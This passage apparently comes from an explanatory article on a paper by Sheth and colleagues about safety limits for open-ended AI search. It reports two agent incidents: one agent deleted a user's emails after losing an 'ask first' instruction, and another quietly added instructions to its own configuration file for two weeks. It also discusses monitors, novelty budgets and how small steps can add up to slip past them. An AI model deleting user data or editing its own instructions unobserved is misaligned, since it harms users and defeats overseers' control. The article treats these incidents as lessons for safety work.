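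Sheth and colleagues also describe two incidents with OpenClaw, an AI agent that works on a user's computer. In one, the user had told the agent to ask before acting, but the software dropped that instruction when the agent's working memory filled up and had to be condensed. The agent then began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In the other, an agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Neither agent appears to have been seeking novelty, but the incidents show why a limit should be stored and enforced somewhere the agent can't lose or edit it.

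Their proposals include keeping agents in isolated test environments, having monitors that need little compute pass suspicious outputs to more capable ones, and allowing exploration only close to behaviour known to be safe. The last proposal resembles SafeOpt and needs a similar measure of distance. They also suggest a novelty budget, which would limit how much each output can differ from the one before. This would give human reviewers time to keep up, but if each design can differ from the last by 1%, a few hundred steps could still lead to something completely unfamiliar.

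Sheth and colleagues claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. They give examples but no proof, and SOOPER's race car learned to drive better without exceeding its safety limit. But that car had one task, a cautious policy to fall back on and a reset after every attempt, which made the trade-off easier.

Critics argue that such limits may be ineffective, or so strict that they prevent useful discoveries. Others point out that open-ended search can itself improve safety, for example by finding, before a model is released, unusual inputs that make it fail. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is valuable, and would accept weaker safeguards in art and games than in medicine or robotics.
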